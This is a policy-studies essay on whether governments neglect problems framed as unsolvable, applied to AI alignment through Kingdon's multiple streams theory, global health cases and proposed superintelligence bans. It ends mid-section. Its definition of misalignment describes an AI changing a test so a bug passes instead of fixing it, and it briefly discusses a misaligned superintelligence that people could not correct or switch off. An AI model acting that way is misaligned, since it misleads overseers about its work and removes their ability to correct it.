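# Do policymakers neglect problems framed as unsolvable? Agenda-setting evidence and the case of AI alignment

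## What does it mean to call a policy problem unsolvable?

Agenda-setting is the part of politics that determines which few subjects get serious attention from a government. Importance alone does not get a problem noticed, because officials have little time and many problems to choose from. A less obvious claim in agenda-setting research is that a solution often has to exist before a problem gets attention. This claim is part of a theory that the political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. In *Multiple streams analysis*, a review of that theory, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists.

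Some researchers and campaigners argue that nobody knows how to make very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe, and a few argue that nobody ever will. Many of them want governments to respond. But if officials set aside problems presented without solutions, these warnings may make a response less likely, because a minister who is convinced the problem is hopeless has less reason to spend time on it.

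Believing a problem is unsolvable could also prompt policymakers to act. A government that believes nobody can make a technology safe has a clear reason to ban it, and can do so without knowing how to make it safe. We need evidence to tell which reaction is more common, but that evidence is hard to interpret while "unsolvable" has several meanings.

### Agendas, conditions and problems

The governmental agenda is the set of subjects that officials are paying serious attention to. The decision agenda is the shorter list of subjects up for a decision, such as a vote or a rule. AI risk is on the governmental agenda when a legislative committee questions experts about it, and it reaches the decision agenda when legislators have a bill and a date to vote on it. Many subjects on the governmental agenda never get that far. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews decades of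 research on why issues that governments take up so often fail to become policy.

Officials can also take up a subject but neglect the part of it that worries a particular group. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the agenda of the US Congress, which found that policymakers' attention to AI in general followed the public's. When Schiff separated the topics, this held for the economic side of AI but not for its ethics. So we can learn little about whether politicians are listening to warnings about AI safety by counting how often they mention AI.

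A problem also differs from a condition, which is a bad state of affairs that people put up with. A condition becomes a problem when people think something should be done about it. Knaggård (2013), in *Framing the Problem*, uses climate change as an example. Storms, floods and rising carbon dioxide readings had no political meaning until scientists and others linked them in an account in which human emissions cause climate change, climate change threatens societies, and lower emissions would reduce the threat.

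Knaggård, who studied Swedish and international climate policy from 1975 to 2007, found that this account included the idea that emissions should fall but did not specify how. A condition can therefore become a problem before anyone has a worked-out plan. But people do seem to need to believe that some kind of action would help, and a message of hopelessness could weaken that belief.

### Alignment and superintelligence

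Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI system to fix a bug and it instead changes the test that detects the bug, the test passes but the bug remains, and the system is to that extent misaligned.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the word more broadly, treating alignment as the goal of making AI act in accordance with human values. This goal is harder because people often disagree about values, whereas a programmer usually knows whether she wanted a fault fixed. Even if aligning AI with human values is impossible, the narrower goal may only be difficult.

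Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that outdid leading scientists, lawyers and military planners would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it does only one thing. Bills and campaigns define the term differently, so two proposals to ban "superintelligence" may cover different systems.

People can usually correct or switch off a weak AI system that has gone wrong, but they might not be able to do that with a misaligned superintelligence. This is why pessimism about alignment so often comes with calls for governments to act.

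### Four things "unsolvable" can mean

A technical fix is a method that makes the technology itself safe or humane, with little change in how people behave. A policy answer is a step a government can take on a problem, such as a rule, ban, budget or treaty, with or without a technical fix. A person who calls a problem unsolvable may mean that no technical fix exists now, that none is possible, that none will come in time, or that no policy answer is feasible.

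The claim that "no technical fix exists now" describes the current state of the art. The title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sounds like a claim about all possible methods. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a narrower reading, that anyone who builds superintelligence with current techniques causes a catastrophe for civilisation. Better techniques would therefore change the conclusion. On this reading, the argument depends on four subclaims that must all hold, one being that current techniques can reach superintelligence.

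"None is possible" is a much stronger claim, and its supporters usually base it on theorems. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that an impossibility theorem shows only that a problem has no solution as the theorem describes it. The paper sorts such theorems into five groups by mechanism (deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability) and finds that some are too specific to apply widely and others depend on unstated assumptions.

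*The Alignment Trap* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. It presents five kinds of impossibility, one of which is that real-world safety rules contain more incompressible information (information that can't be described more briefly) than any feasible neural network can store. If that is right, no feasible network can hold all the rules, so safety can't be guaranteed. A network that holds most of them might still be safe enough for many purposes, and deciding how much safety is enough takes a judgement about risk, not only a proof. Defenders of the impossibility view can fairly reply that a single failure of a superintelligence could be irreversible, so anything short of a guarantee is too little. The dispute is then about how bad a failure would be and how much risk people should accept, as well as about the mathematics.

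Großmann argues for impossibility on different grounds. Alignment presumes a stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values, which on this view we do not have, and any concrete version of the goal is unsolvable. Where alignment looks solvable, success would not necessarily prevent the harm, because much of it would come from interactions among many people and many machines. Unlike the others, this last objection is that a working solution would not be enough.

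"None will come in time" is a claim about relative rates of progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) centers on this kind of claim, arguing that alignment research is young and has made little progress, that nobody knows how hard the remaining work is, and that developers may reach superintelligence first. A short pause would be enough if AI could do the alignment research itself, but the paper says that AI companies have published no detailed plans for this. The approach also needs early systems that are either already aligned or misaligned but still useful under supervision.

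If "unsolvable" means that a solution won't arrive in time, a government can make the claim false by enforcing a halt to development, which would allow more time to find one. A forecast that alignment will come too late therefore applies only if governments leave the pace of development alone.

The claim that "no policy answer is feasible" is about politics and enforcement. Someone who holds this view may think that rival states would never keep to a limit on AI, or that inspectors could not detect a breach, and still be quite hopeful about the engineering. Peters (2005), in *The Problem of Policy Problems*, argues more generally that a problem can resist solution because of its politics or its substance, but admits that the two are hard to separate in a case like poverty.

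The three claims about technical fixes differ in strength. If no fix is possible, none will come in time, and if none will come in time, none exists now. The reverse does not follow, so evidence that today's methods fail is weak support for the view that all methods must fail. None of the three claims implies that policy cannot help.

Peters also describes a milder sense of "unsolvable", which people easily slip into using. Some problems are chronic, so governments treat them repeatedly without finishing. For example, governments bring inflation down, unemployment rises, and they start over. Großmann ends close to this view, describing AI safety as a continuing challenge that no test of a single model's properties could settle permanently. A chronic problem can have good policy answers, but they need regular renewal.

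### Technical fixes against policy answers

Each of the two kinds of remedy may or may not be available, which gives four cases. Peters discusses material for three of them, and smoking is an example of the fourth. A policy remedy is "available" if a government could adopt it, make it last, and expect it to reduce the harm.

| | Policy answer available | No policy answer available |
|---|---|---|
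| **Technical fix available** | Childhood diseases: vaccines work, and most people agree that children should have them | Abortion in the United States: the medical technique is simple and well known, but moral disagreement keeps reopening the question |
| **No technical fix available** | Smoking: nobody has made a cigarette that is safe to smoke, but governments can tax cigarettes and forbid smoking indoors | Ending drug use: experts propose many causes and many remedies, and nobody has fully verified any of the remedies |

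The table's entry for drug use needs explaining, because governments can ban drugs. Most have banned many, but people still use them. Passing a law is therefore weaker than having a policy answer in the table's sense, and anyone who proposes to ban superintelligence has to show that the ban would be effective. That dispute is about which column AI belongs in, not whether alignment is possible.

"Alignment is hopeless", by contrast, is a claim about the rows. If it is true, AI belongs in the bottom row, but the claim doesn't determine whether it sits beside smoking or drug use. Pessimists about alignment draw different policy conclusions. *The Alignment Trap* proposes limiting AI capability to a level at which people can still verify safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out an international halt. *Understanding as an Explicit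 and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reproduces treaty text under which states would neither develop superintelligence nor permit activities that materially advance towards it. The stated reason for the wider restriction is uncertainty about when further progress would produce superintelligence, so the parties would not have to agree that alignment is impossible.

People can support a ban and still think a solution may be found. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) treats prohibition and alignment as alternative strategies and calls alignment "educational rather than carceral". Yet it also quotes a late 2025 public statement whose signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which leaves room for the research.

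Officials can also act before a policy answer is ready. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argue that when policymakers know very little and an event forces them to decide, they turn to ad hoc rules. Their main example is the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a serious possible harm justifies restriction before it is proven. Their argument is theoretical, and they derive hypotheses from it for others to test. If they are right, the lack of a technical fix matters less than Kingdon's theory suggests, at least in a crisis.

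The case in the top row is also harder than it looks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists dangers that would remain even if researchers solved alignment quickly, including mass unemployment, human misuse, and the concentration of power in the hands of whoever controls the system. Similarly, someone still had to pay for vaccines and deliver them.

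### Four outcomes to tell apart

A government told that a problem has no technical fix can respond in at least four ways, and the evidence has to distinguish between them.

A government that considers a problem unsolvable may neglect it. The subject then leaves the governmental agenda or never gets onto it: committees hold no hearings, ministers stop mentioning it, and nobody drafts a bill. Or the government may prohibit the technology, with a binding rule against building or using it. Some US legislators favored prohibition in 2026 and introduced bills to ban superintelligence, though a bill has no legal force unless it passes.

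A government may fund a search for a solution, through research grants or a public institute. This is a natural response if "unsolvable" means that no technical fix exists now, but few governments will knowingly fund a search for something that cannot exist. Claims that a fix is impossible could therefore rule out research funding, leaving a ban and neglect as the main candidates.

A government may instead take small or token measures, such as a reporting duty, a commission or a yearly review. A small measure reduces the harm a little or prepares the ground for a larger one, while a token measure mainly lets officials be seen to act. Outsiders may be unable to tell them apart in the first year or two. Peters notes that governments facing problems they regard as insoluble often fall back on procedure, which at least forces them to revisit the problem periodically.

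Governments can combine these responses, for instance by funding alignment research while ignoring calls for a ban. Cairney and Zahariadis describe an almost unlimited supply of problems that could reach the top of the agenda, of which very few do. An example of politicians ignoring a hopeless-sounding problem is therefore weak evidence that the framing caused the neglect. A more useful test would compare that problem with a similarly serious and well-publicized one that was presented to the same politicians with a solution.

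## Why would a problem need a solution to reach the decision agenda?

Kingdon thought that governments seldom work in the order common sense suggests, in which officials notice a problem, ask their staff for options and choose the best one. If they did, an unsolvable problem would at least get a hearing, because nobody would know it was unsolvable until the staff had looked for options and found none. Kingdon took his alternative from research on how universities make decisions.

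### The garbage can

In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) describe "organized anarchies", organizations whose members have vague and inconsistent goals, don't really understand how the organization gets its results, and drift in and out of its decisions. Universities were their main example, but they thought that almost any organization is like this some of the time, and that this is conspicuous in public ones.

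Problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities flow through an organized anarchy largely independently of one another. A choice opportunity is an occasion when people expect a decision, such as a contract to sign or a post to fill. This is the garbage can of the title. People throw in whatever problems and solutions they have, and the outcome depends on what is in the can and how soon someone empties it.

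Solutions are the odd item on that list, since we usually think people produce them in response to problems. Cohen and colleagues treat a solution as somebody's product, which may exist before the problem it is used to solve. Their example is the computer, which payroll managers did not simply discover when they needed one. They call it "an answer actively looking for a question".

They also built a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. The organization makes a choice once its members have put in enough energy to resolve every problem attached to that choice. Their energy is first multiplied by a "solution coefficient" between 0 and 1, which is higher when the supply of solutions is better. In the main runs, the coefficient is 0.6.

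At the middle of three difficulty settings, each problem needs 2.2 units of energy. A choice with three problems therefore needs 6.6 units, and with a coefficient of 0.6 the members have to put in 11 units. Together they have 5.5 units per period, so the choice takes two periods of everyone's undivided attention. With a coefficient of 0.3 it would take four periods, and at zero no amount of attention would be enough.

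In the simulation, each member works on whichever open choice is closest to completion, and problems move towards the choices that look closest to a decision. Attention therefore goes to choices near a decision, which may not be where the need is greatest. This is a reason to expect hopeless problems to get less attention, but the simulation can't establish that they do, because the coefficient applies to all problems alike and no run compares a hopeless problem with a solvable one.

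### Three streams and a window

Kingdon applied the idea to the US federal government, drawing on panel interviews with more than 240 participants, by the political scientist Gary Mucciaroni's count. Kingdon's version, the multiple streams framework, has three streams: problems, policies and politics.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that policymakers regard as problems. *From policy theory to application* (Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes three ways a condition comes to policymakers' attention. An indicator, such as a housing affordability index, may worsen. A focusing event may occur, such as a flood or a leading politician's obesity-related illness. Or feedback may show that an existing program isn't working.

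The policy stream contains the ideas that specialists in the civil service, academia, consultancies and interest groups are working on. The political stream consists of the government and parliament, the campaigns of interest groups, and the national mood as politicians perceive it, which may not match the opinion polls.

A policy window is a short period in which advocates have a real chance of pushing a proposal through. It can open in the problem stream, for instance after a disaster, or in the political stream, for instance after an election. Someone then has to join a problem to a policy answer and a political opportunity, which is called coupling. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). Ken Livingstone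 was one when, as mayor of London, he promoted a charge for driving into the city center and tied his re-election to its success.

Coupling can start with a problem or a solution. After a flood, someone who has long wanted a flood barrier may offer it as the answer (consequential coupling). Or a party may win an election with a favorite policy, such as selling state-owned companies, and look for a problem to justify it (doctrinal coupling). In both cases the policy exists before the decision.

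### A subject with no worked-out alternative

A problem needs a solution mainly because of timing. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains that policymakers' attention lurches from issue to issue, while a workable proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop. He quotes Kingdon's remark that when a policy window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". If a problem gets attention before it has a solution, policymakers will have moved on to something else by the time one is ready.

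Kingdon's own claim is mainly about the decision agenda. He held that problems or political events can put a subject on the governmental agenda by themselves. A train crash, for example, can lead to hearings even if no one knows how to prevent the next one. But a subject is much more likely to reach the decision agenda when someone has joined a problem, a solution and political support. Kingdon described a subject's place on the decision agenda as "fleeting" if any of the three is missing, so a solution is one of three requirements.

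Cairney's later account goes further, saying that policymakers will not dwell on problems that cannot be solved. This is a claim about attention in general, so it applies to the governmental agenda too. Herweg and colleagues are more cautious. Their core hypothesis is that a change to the agenda becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. In their account, the streams can be ready with just one workable alternative and a senior politician willing to build a majority for it.

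Cairney's version implies that officials will soon stop holding hearings on a problem they believe is hopeless, while Kingdon's allows the hearings to continue, perhaps for years, without a vote. Someone who counts only hearings and speeches might therefore conclude that politicians are taking the problem seriously, but Kingdon's theory is about whether a problem reaches a decision, not whether it gets hearings.

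A second reason concerns what people count as a problem. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979), held that a difficulty is a problem only if something can be done about it. By this definition, the movement of the ground in an earthquake is only a difficulty, and no government has a program to stop it, because nobody knows how. But the collapse of badly built apartment blocks is a problem, which many governments address with building codes.

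So "something can be done" need not mean that anyone can remove the cause. If nobody can align a superintelligence, making one safe no longer counts as a problem in Wildavsky's sense, but preventing people from building one still might. A weakness of the dictum is that officials often can't learn whether anything can be done until they treat the difficulty as a problem, for instance by paying for research. If they apply the dictum too early, they rule out work that might show something can be done.

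Politicians also think about their careers. Hemesath and Wenzelburger cite research suggesting that politicians hesitate to spend time on a poorly defined issue and avoid causes with a high risk of failure or backlash. Ministers share the blame for ignoring a hopeless problem with every predecessor who ignored it, but if they take it up and fail, the failure is their own.

### The tests a proposal has to pass

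An idea also has to survive discussion and revision among specialists. Kingdon compared the policy stream to the "primeval soup" in which biologists think life began. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* reproduces the passage, in which ideas float around a community of specialists, collide and combine, and a few survive. The specialists try them out over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in bills that they don't expect to pass. Kingdon called this "softening up", and it gets people used to an idea while the idea itself changes.

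According to Cairney and Zahariadis, whether an idea survives depends on whether it would work if a government carried it out, whether it fits the specialists' values, whether its likely cost is tolerable, and whether there is a reasonable chance that the public and elected politicians would accept it. A ban can be judged by all four tests.

Kingdon's criterion of technical feasibility applies to the proposal, so even a ban on a hopeless technology can meet it if officials can define, detect and stop what they are forbidding. A ban on smoking in restaurants is easy to enforce because anyone in the room can see a lit cigarette. The US ban on alcohol, in force from 1920 to 1933, was much harder to enforce, since people could make drink at home or smuggle it in. The feasibility of a ban on superintelligence would depend largely on whether building it takes data centers large enough for inspectors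 to find.

Whether a proposal passes the test of values depends partly on which values people think are at stake. According to Cairney, campaigners for tobacco control learned to set a right to clean air against the right to smoke, and to talk about harm to children. These arguments present a smoking ban as protection for bystanders rather than an attack on personal freedom. A ban on an activity fails the test when specialists still see the activity as a freedom, or as progress that a government should not stop.

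Most of the cost of a ban comes from enforcement and from what people have to give up. Governments long valued tobacco for its jobs, exports and tax revenue, as Cairney and Zahariadis note, and a complete ban would have sacrificed all of these. A ban on a technology that nobody has built yet takes nothing from existing users, but governments may still be reluctant to give up the benefits they hope for. Worries about cost often lead to scaled-down proposals, so a campaign for a total ban may end with a restriction on particular uses or places.

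A proposal can gain or lose acceptance without changing. In 1919 enough American states supported a ban on alcohol to add it to the Constitution, and by the end of 1933 enough of them supported repealing it. A proposal that no official would support today may therefore be worth keeping, and a ban may not last even if it once passed every test.

### Why the solutions are there first

People develop solutions for many reasons besides solving the problem to which those solutions are eventually applied. In the University of Utah extract, Kingdon says they may want to keep their jobs or expand their units. Cairney and Zahariadis add that a solution may have started as the answer to a different problem, may justify the work of a public organization, or may help somebody win an election. Experienced advocates also prepare proposals for problems that have not yet come up, because they know that a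 policy window will be short.

An advocate who can hand policymakers a finished proposal when a crisis comes is therefore in a much better position than one who can only warn them. In the United States, advocates can also attach their proposals to bills already moving through Congress. Draft treaty text against building superintelligence is useful in this way, whatever its merits, because it is ready before anyone in power has asked for it.

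The proposal that is ready may not be the one that fits the problem best. If advocates look for problems to attach their solutions to, some will pick problems that those solutions do little to solve, and officials in a hurry may not notice. When a government adopts a measure after a disaster, we can infer that the measure was available and acceptable, but we can't infer much about whether it was the right one.

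How far advocates can create their own opportunities depends on the size of the political system. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney argues from later studies that entrepreneurs in smaller systems, such as a regional government, can sometimes make the waves themselves, like Poseidon.

### Germany's labor market reforms, 1998 to 2005

The Hartz reforms in Germany, which Herweg and colleagues use as an illustration, show both how the streams work and where the theory is hard to pin down. Gerhard Schröder became chancellor in October 1998, leading a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. He had promised to reduce unemployment to 3.5 million. For more than three years the problem was on the governmental agenda, in that ministers talked about it constantly, but no major reform was up for decision.

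Early in 2002 the problem stream changed. Unemployment was above four million, an election was due in September, and in February auditors reported that the employment offices had badly misstated how many people they placed in jobs. In the theory's terms, the government faced a bad indicator, bad feedback and a focusing event within a few weeks. In a 2016 study that Herweg and colleagues draw on, the political scientist Reimut Zohlnhöfer used statements by Peter Hartz, a Volkswagen executive, to argue that the chancellor thought his re-election was in danger unless the government acted.

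Schröder appointed a commission led by Hartz on February 22, 2002. It reported on August 16, and the coalition narrowly won the election on September 22. The first two Hartz laws took effect in January 2003, the third in January 2004 and the fourth in January 2005. The fourth law merged two benefits for the long-term unemployed and left many of them with less money.

Herweg and colleagues explain how even a Social Democratic government can come to cut benefits. An entrepreneur who persuades the government that a cut is necessary to reduce unemployment has tied an unwelcome policy to a goal the government already holds. The politicians may also have misread the political stream. Zohlnhöfer found that key actors misjudged the national mood, and large protests against the fourth law followed in the summer of 2004.

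The case supports part of the theory. A serious and familiar problem went years without a policy window, and policymakers acted quickly once the politics and a set of proposals came together. The case fits less well with the idea that a solution must exist before the window opens, because the commission put its package together in the six months afterwards. Many parts of the package were older, as a defender of Kingdon could point out, and German specialists had discussed merging the two benefits before 2002. But almost any problem has some old proposals for solving it. If those are enough to count as an available solution, it is hard to imagine a success that would contradict the theory.

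Researchers who use the framework know about this difficulty. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later summaries of the theory, but only 334 of them applied it. They also acknowledge complaints that studies applying the theory often fail to define or measure its main concepts. Herweg and colleagues recommend studying windows that opened and closed without any change. Without such cases, a researcher can always start from a reform, identify the three streams in hindsight and conclude that they met.

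The German case also suggests that a problem can reach the decision agenda without a finished proposal. In February 2002 Schröder had no package to announce, but he could reasonably expect a commission to produce one. Perhaps officials need only believe that a solution is within reach. If so, calling a problem unsolvable could reduce its chances of reaching the agenda more than having no proposal yet, because it directly contradicts that belief.

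### When nobody knows enough to have a solution

In a paper on ad hoc rules published online in December 2025, Hemesath and Wenzelburger argue that Kingdon's theory misses cases where governments act without a worked-out proposal, because he considered only one kind of ambiguity. In the Washington he described, officials had too much information and too many ways of reading it. Hemesath and Wenzelburger call this interpretative ambiguity and contrast it with epistemic ambiguity, in which officials have too little information to know where to start.

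They illustrate the difference with a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first the ambiguity is epistemic, because nobody knows whether the rise is temporary, what caused it, which neighborhoods are at risk or even what data to collect. Once some data are in, residents and experts argue over whether to build sea walls or restrict housing, and whether to trust the data at all. The ambiguity is then interpretative, and Kingdon's theory describes the politics well.

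In the early phase, specialists can't say whether a measure would work against something they don't understand, so technical feasibility matters less as a test of proposals, and values and expected public support matter more. The measures left in the policy stream are mostly general or stopgap, often copied from other fields. Hemesath and Wenzelburger therefore add an exception to the standard hypothesis that a proposal that fails these tests is much less likely to reach the agenda. The exception covers proposals that offer an ad hoc solution under epistemic ambiguity.

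One of their examples of precaution is the European moratorium on genetically modified crops. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new ones, although the evidence of harm was thin. Campaigners in such cases argue that the uncertainty itself is dangerous and that waiting is riskier than acting. These arguments are hard to refute because there is little evidence on either side.

The argument suggests that governments will prohibit a technology with no technical fix only under certain conditions. People first have to be worried, either because a focusing event occurs and a trusted expert recommends caution, or because a respected figure makes the uncertainty itself a public concern. If an expert can calm people down, the policy window may never open. Politicians must also think that a show of caution is less risky for them than ignoring the issue. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect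 policymakers to leave an issue alone when it is uncertain and few people care about it.

Even when these conditions hold, a ban is only one possible result. The two also mention rules aimed at the worst case, symbolic measures, and postponing a decision until more is known. Based on selected examples, they consider precautionary policies particularly likely, but their hypotheses give no reliable way to predict which response a government will choose. They also describe ad hoc solutions as temporary, which suggests a moratorium more than a permanent ban. They expect that, as knowledge accumulates, rival camps will form and far-reaching measures will become harder to sustain.

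Superintelligence would probably count as epistemically ambiguous. Hemesath and Wenzelburger suggest measuring epistemic ambiguity by how new the phenomenon is, how little data exists and how much experts disagree, and a system that does not yet exist scores high on all three. But expert disagreement could weaken the case for precaution as well as strengthen it, because a government that wants reassurance can find a reputable expert to provide it.

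Ignorance makes room for ad hoc solutions, but a proof that alignment is impossible would replace ignorance with knowledge. A government that accepted such a proof would face a known danger, and a ban would have to pass the ordinary tests of feasibility, values, cost and acceptance. "Nobody knows whether anyone can make this safe" is a weaker claim than "nobody ever will", but it fits the conditions for precaution more closely. If the extension is right, campaigners who want a moratorium may do better with the weaker claim, though this is an inference from hypotheses that still need testing.

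## Are problems without solutions in fact neglected?

Kingdon's evidence came from health and transport policy in Washington. Between 1976 and 1979 he conducted four rounds of interviews with congressional staff, civil servants, presidential appointees, lobbyists and researchers, asking which subjects were taking up their time. He also wrote 23 case studies of policy ideas, including some that didn't take off. Because he repeated the interviews, he had a record of what people were paying attention to before anyone knew which subjects would end in a law.

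One of his cases fits the theory closely. In 1970 the rising cost of public health insurance alarmed the Nixon administration. Paul Ellwood, a physician, told officials about organizations that cover a member's care for a fixed fee. These had existed for decades, but Ellwood renamed them health maintenance organizations and presented them as a way to control costs. The administration adopted the idea, and Congress passed a law to support health maintenance organizations in 1973.

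In the late 1970s, by contrast, Washington had several detailed plans for national health insurance and adopted none of them. So having a solution isn't enough to get a policy adopted, but we can't learn from this case what happens to problems without solutions. Kingdon's two fields, health and transport, probably contained few such problems, because specialists in them nearly always have some proposal for whatever worries them.

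### Three safety laws in the US Senate

Walker (1977), in *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate*, asked which problems senators take up when they are free to choose. Much of the Senate's time goes to business it can't avoid, such as budgets and expiring programs. Walker argued that, for the rest, senators prefer problems that affect many people, come with convincing evidence of their seriousness, and have an easily understood solution.

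He developed the argument from federal laws on traffic safety (1966), coal mines (1969) and workplace safety (1970). He compared death rates with coverage in the *New York Times*, measured in column inches of its index, and with the number of technical publications for professionals. He also studied the legislative careers of every senator who served between 1946 and 1972 to find out which kinds become activists.

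Traffic safety fits the criterion well. Engineers already knew that seat belts and padded interiors reduce injuries, and a law requiring them is easy to explain. But senators had other reasons to act. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the car industry in 1965, and the news that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him caused a scandal a few months before the law passed.

Coal mining fits this pattern less well, at least if a solution means a technical fix. Walker's footnotes on the state of the art in mine safety cite a June 1971 *Wall Street Journal* report on a research effort to remove some of the deadly hazards. Congress had passed the law about 18 months earlier. The senators did have an easily understood policy solution, since they could limit coal dust and require inspections without waiting for engineers to work out how to make a mine safe.

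Three laws are also less evidence than they seem. Walker thought that success with car safety encouraged senators to look for similar issues. If so, the traffic law helped bring about the coal and workplace laws, and the three are not independent tests. And since all three problems reached the agenda, we can't tell whether an easily understood solution made the difference without knowing how many of the safety problems that senators ignored had one too.

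Walker's criterion applies only where senators have a choice. In *Questions for Week 10*, a sheet for a graduate course on agenda-setting, Baumgartner (2014) asks students whether the Farm Bill is compulsory business and what makes anything compulsory. The sheet also describes a dispute over whether a majority party in Congress can block votes on compulsory items that divide its members. If it can't, Congress will consider a problem that has a deadline whether or not anyone knows how to solve it.

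### Global health problems that stayed neglected

Research on global health is more useful here, because it includes problems that governments went on neglecting. In *Generation of political priority for global health initiatives*, Shiffman and Smith (2007) studied a campaign that international agencies launched in 1987 to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. They used archives and interviews with people connected to the campaign to try to trace why it had or hadn't won support. They concluded that after twenty years the campaign was still at an early stage.

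They had a demanding definition of success. As *Building a global policy agenda to prioritize preterm birth* summarizes it, an issue has political priority when leaders express sustained concern about it in public and in private, their governments and organizations enact policies on it, and they spend money in proportion to its severity. An issue can therefore be on the governmental agenda, or even the decision agenda, without having political priority.

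Shiffman and Smith explain an issue's priority by eleven factors in four groups: the strength of the people and organizations involved, the ideas they use to portray the issue, the political context, and the issue's characteristics. One factor is whether effective interventions exist, meaning measures that are clearly explained, cheap, simple to carry out and backed by evidence. The campaign had difficulties in all four groups.

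Doctors have known for decades how to prevent most maternal deaths, which are now rare in rich countries, but campaigners could not agree on what poor countries should do first, for instance whether to train more midwives or to improve emergency care in hospitals. The case therefore provides little evidence about problems that nobody knows how to solve. It does suggest that a problem with a known cure can still lack an agreed policy, and that this may be enough to limit the attention it gets.

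In *Generating political priority for maternal mortality reduction in 5 developing countries* (2007), Shiffman also compared Guatemala, Honduras, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. All five had the same medical knowledge available, which makes this a better comparison than most. He found that the factors that shaped priority included pressure and money from international agencies, the cohesion of the national specialists, the presence of political champions, and clear policy alternatives showing that the problem could be overcome.

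That last factor is close to Kingdon's claim, and it concerns what leaders believe as much as what is true. National leaders had to be shown a way to reduce the deaths before they would prioritize doing so. But there were only five countries and more than five factors, so nobody can work out how much any one factor mattered. A country with a cohesive group of specialists will probably also have clear proposals, because such groups write them.

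A comparison between HIV/AIDS and malnutrition is harder to reconcile with the claim. *Generating political priority for global health initiatives*, a set of seminar slides by Shiffman, lists both as high-burden problems, but HIV/AIDS as having high political support and malnutrition as having low support. HIV has no generally available cure, and the drug combinations that made it survivable arrived only in 1996. Several remedies for malnutrition, such as iodized salt and vitamin A supplements, are old and cheap. If the availability of solutions determined political support, we might expect malnutrition to have more of it. A defender of the theory could answer that ending malnutrition as a whole is a much vaguer goal than providing any of those remedies, and that by 2007 donors could simply pay for HIV treatment.

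Researchers still use Shiffman and Smith's framework. For example, *Challenges to generating political prioritization for adolescent sexual and reproductive health* applies it to Kenya, and *Political prioritization of prevention of mother-to-child transmission of HIV and syphilis*, from 2026, applies it to Ghana, Mozambique and Sudan. Both are qualitative studies of a few cases, so it is again hard to separate the factors.

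One of them, *Crises are a perpetual restart*, is a 2025 comparison of maternal and newborn health in four fragile or war-affected settings. It covers every part of the framework except external framing, for which the data were insufficient. External framing is how advocates present an issue to political leaders and the public, so it would include the message "this can't be solved".

### Causes that campaigners turn down

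Campaign organizations choose many of the problems that ministers hear about. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied how groups concerned with human security, meaning the safety of individuals rather than states, make these choices. In *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), she took a cause that had received little attention, the stigma against children born of wartime rape, and held focus groups about it with humanitarian practitioners. She coded their comments for signs of the explanations other scholars had proposed for why advocates adopt some issues and not others.

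Studying a neglected cause avoids the bias of looking only at causes that gained attention, but a single case can't show what distinguishes neglected causes from the rest. Carpenter concluded that whether a cause is adopted depends mainly on relations between networks of campaigners, and less on what happens within any one network. A cause that involves both children's rights and sexual violence can be neglected because neither group of campaigners regards it as theirs, whether or not the stigma can be reduced.

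Carpenter and colleagues later held focus groups on how leading organizations choose their causes, reported in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014). Participants brought up five sets of factors: the qualities of the person promoting a cause, the qualities of the organization that might adopt it, the political context, the attributes of the issue, and the relations among organizations in the network. But when they judged particular causes, they relied much more consistently on the last two.

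This seems to support the idea that some issues are intrinsically easier to take up. But Carpenter and colleagues add that relations in the network help shape how people see an issue's attributes. A cause may look more winnable once a respected organization has backed it. If so, campaigners may sometimes pick up from one another the judgement that a problem has no solution, and a well-connected organization could change that judgement without discovering anything new about the problem.

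Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* describes other attributes that help a cause. According to E-International Relations' *Review*, they include an obviously vulnerable victim and an obviously guilty perpetrator. One of the book's cases is the campaign against autonomous weapons. A few academics were calling for limits on such weapons by 2009, but the large disarmament organizations showed little interest. Human Rights Watch took up the cause in 2012, and a coalition launched a campaign for a ban the following year. A ban was available as a solution throughout those years, so having a solution can't explain why the organizations changed their minds.

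Focus groups record the reasons people give, which may not be their real ones. Practitioners may be more comfortable telling a researcher that a cause was impractical than that it would have annoyed a donor. These focus groups also covered decisions by campaigners, who, unlike governments, can decline a subject.

### How often anyone has tested the theory

Kingdon's theory is popular, but later research has not settled the question. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, examined 41 studies, most of them from a list that Nikolaos Zahariadis, a leading proponent of the theory, compiled to show the field at its best. Only three of the 41 tested hypotheses.

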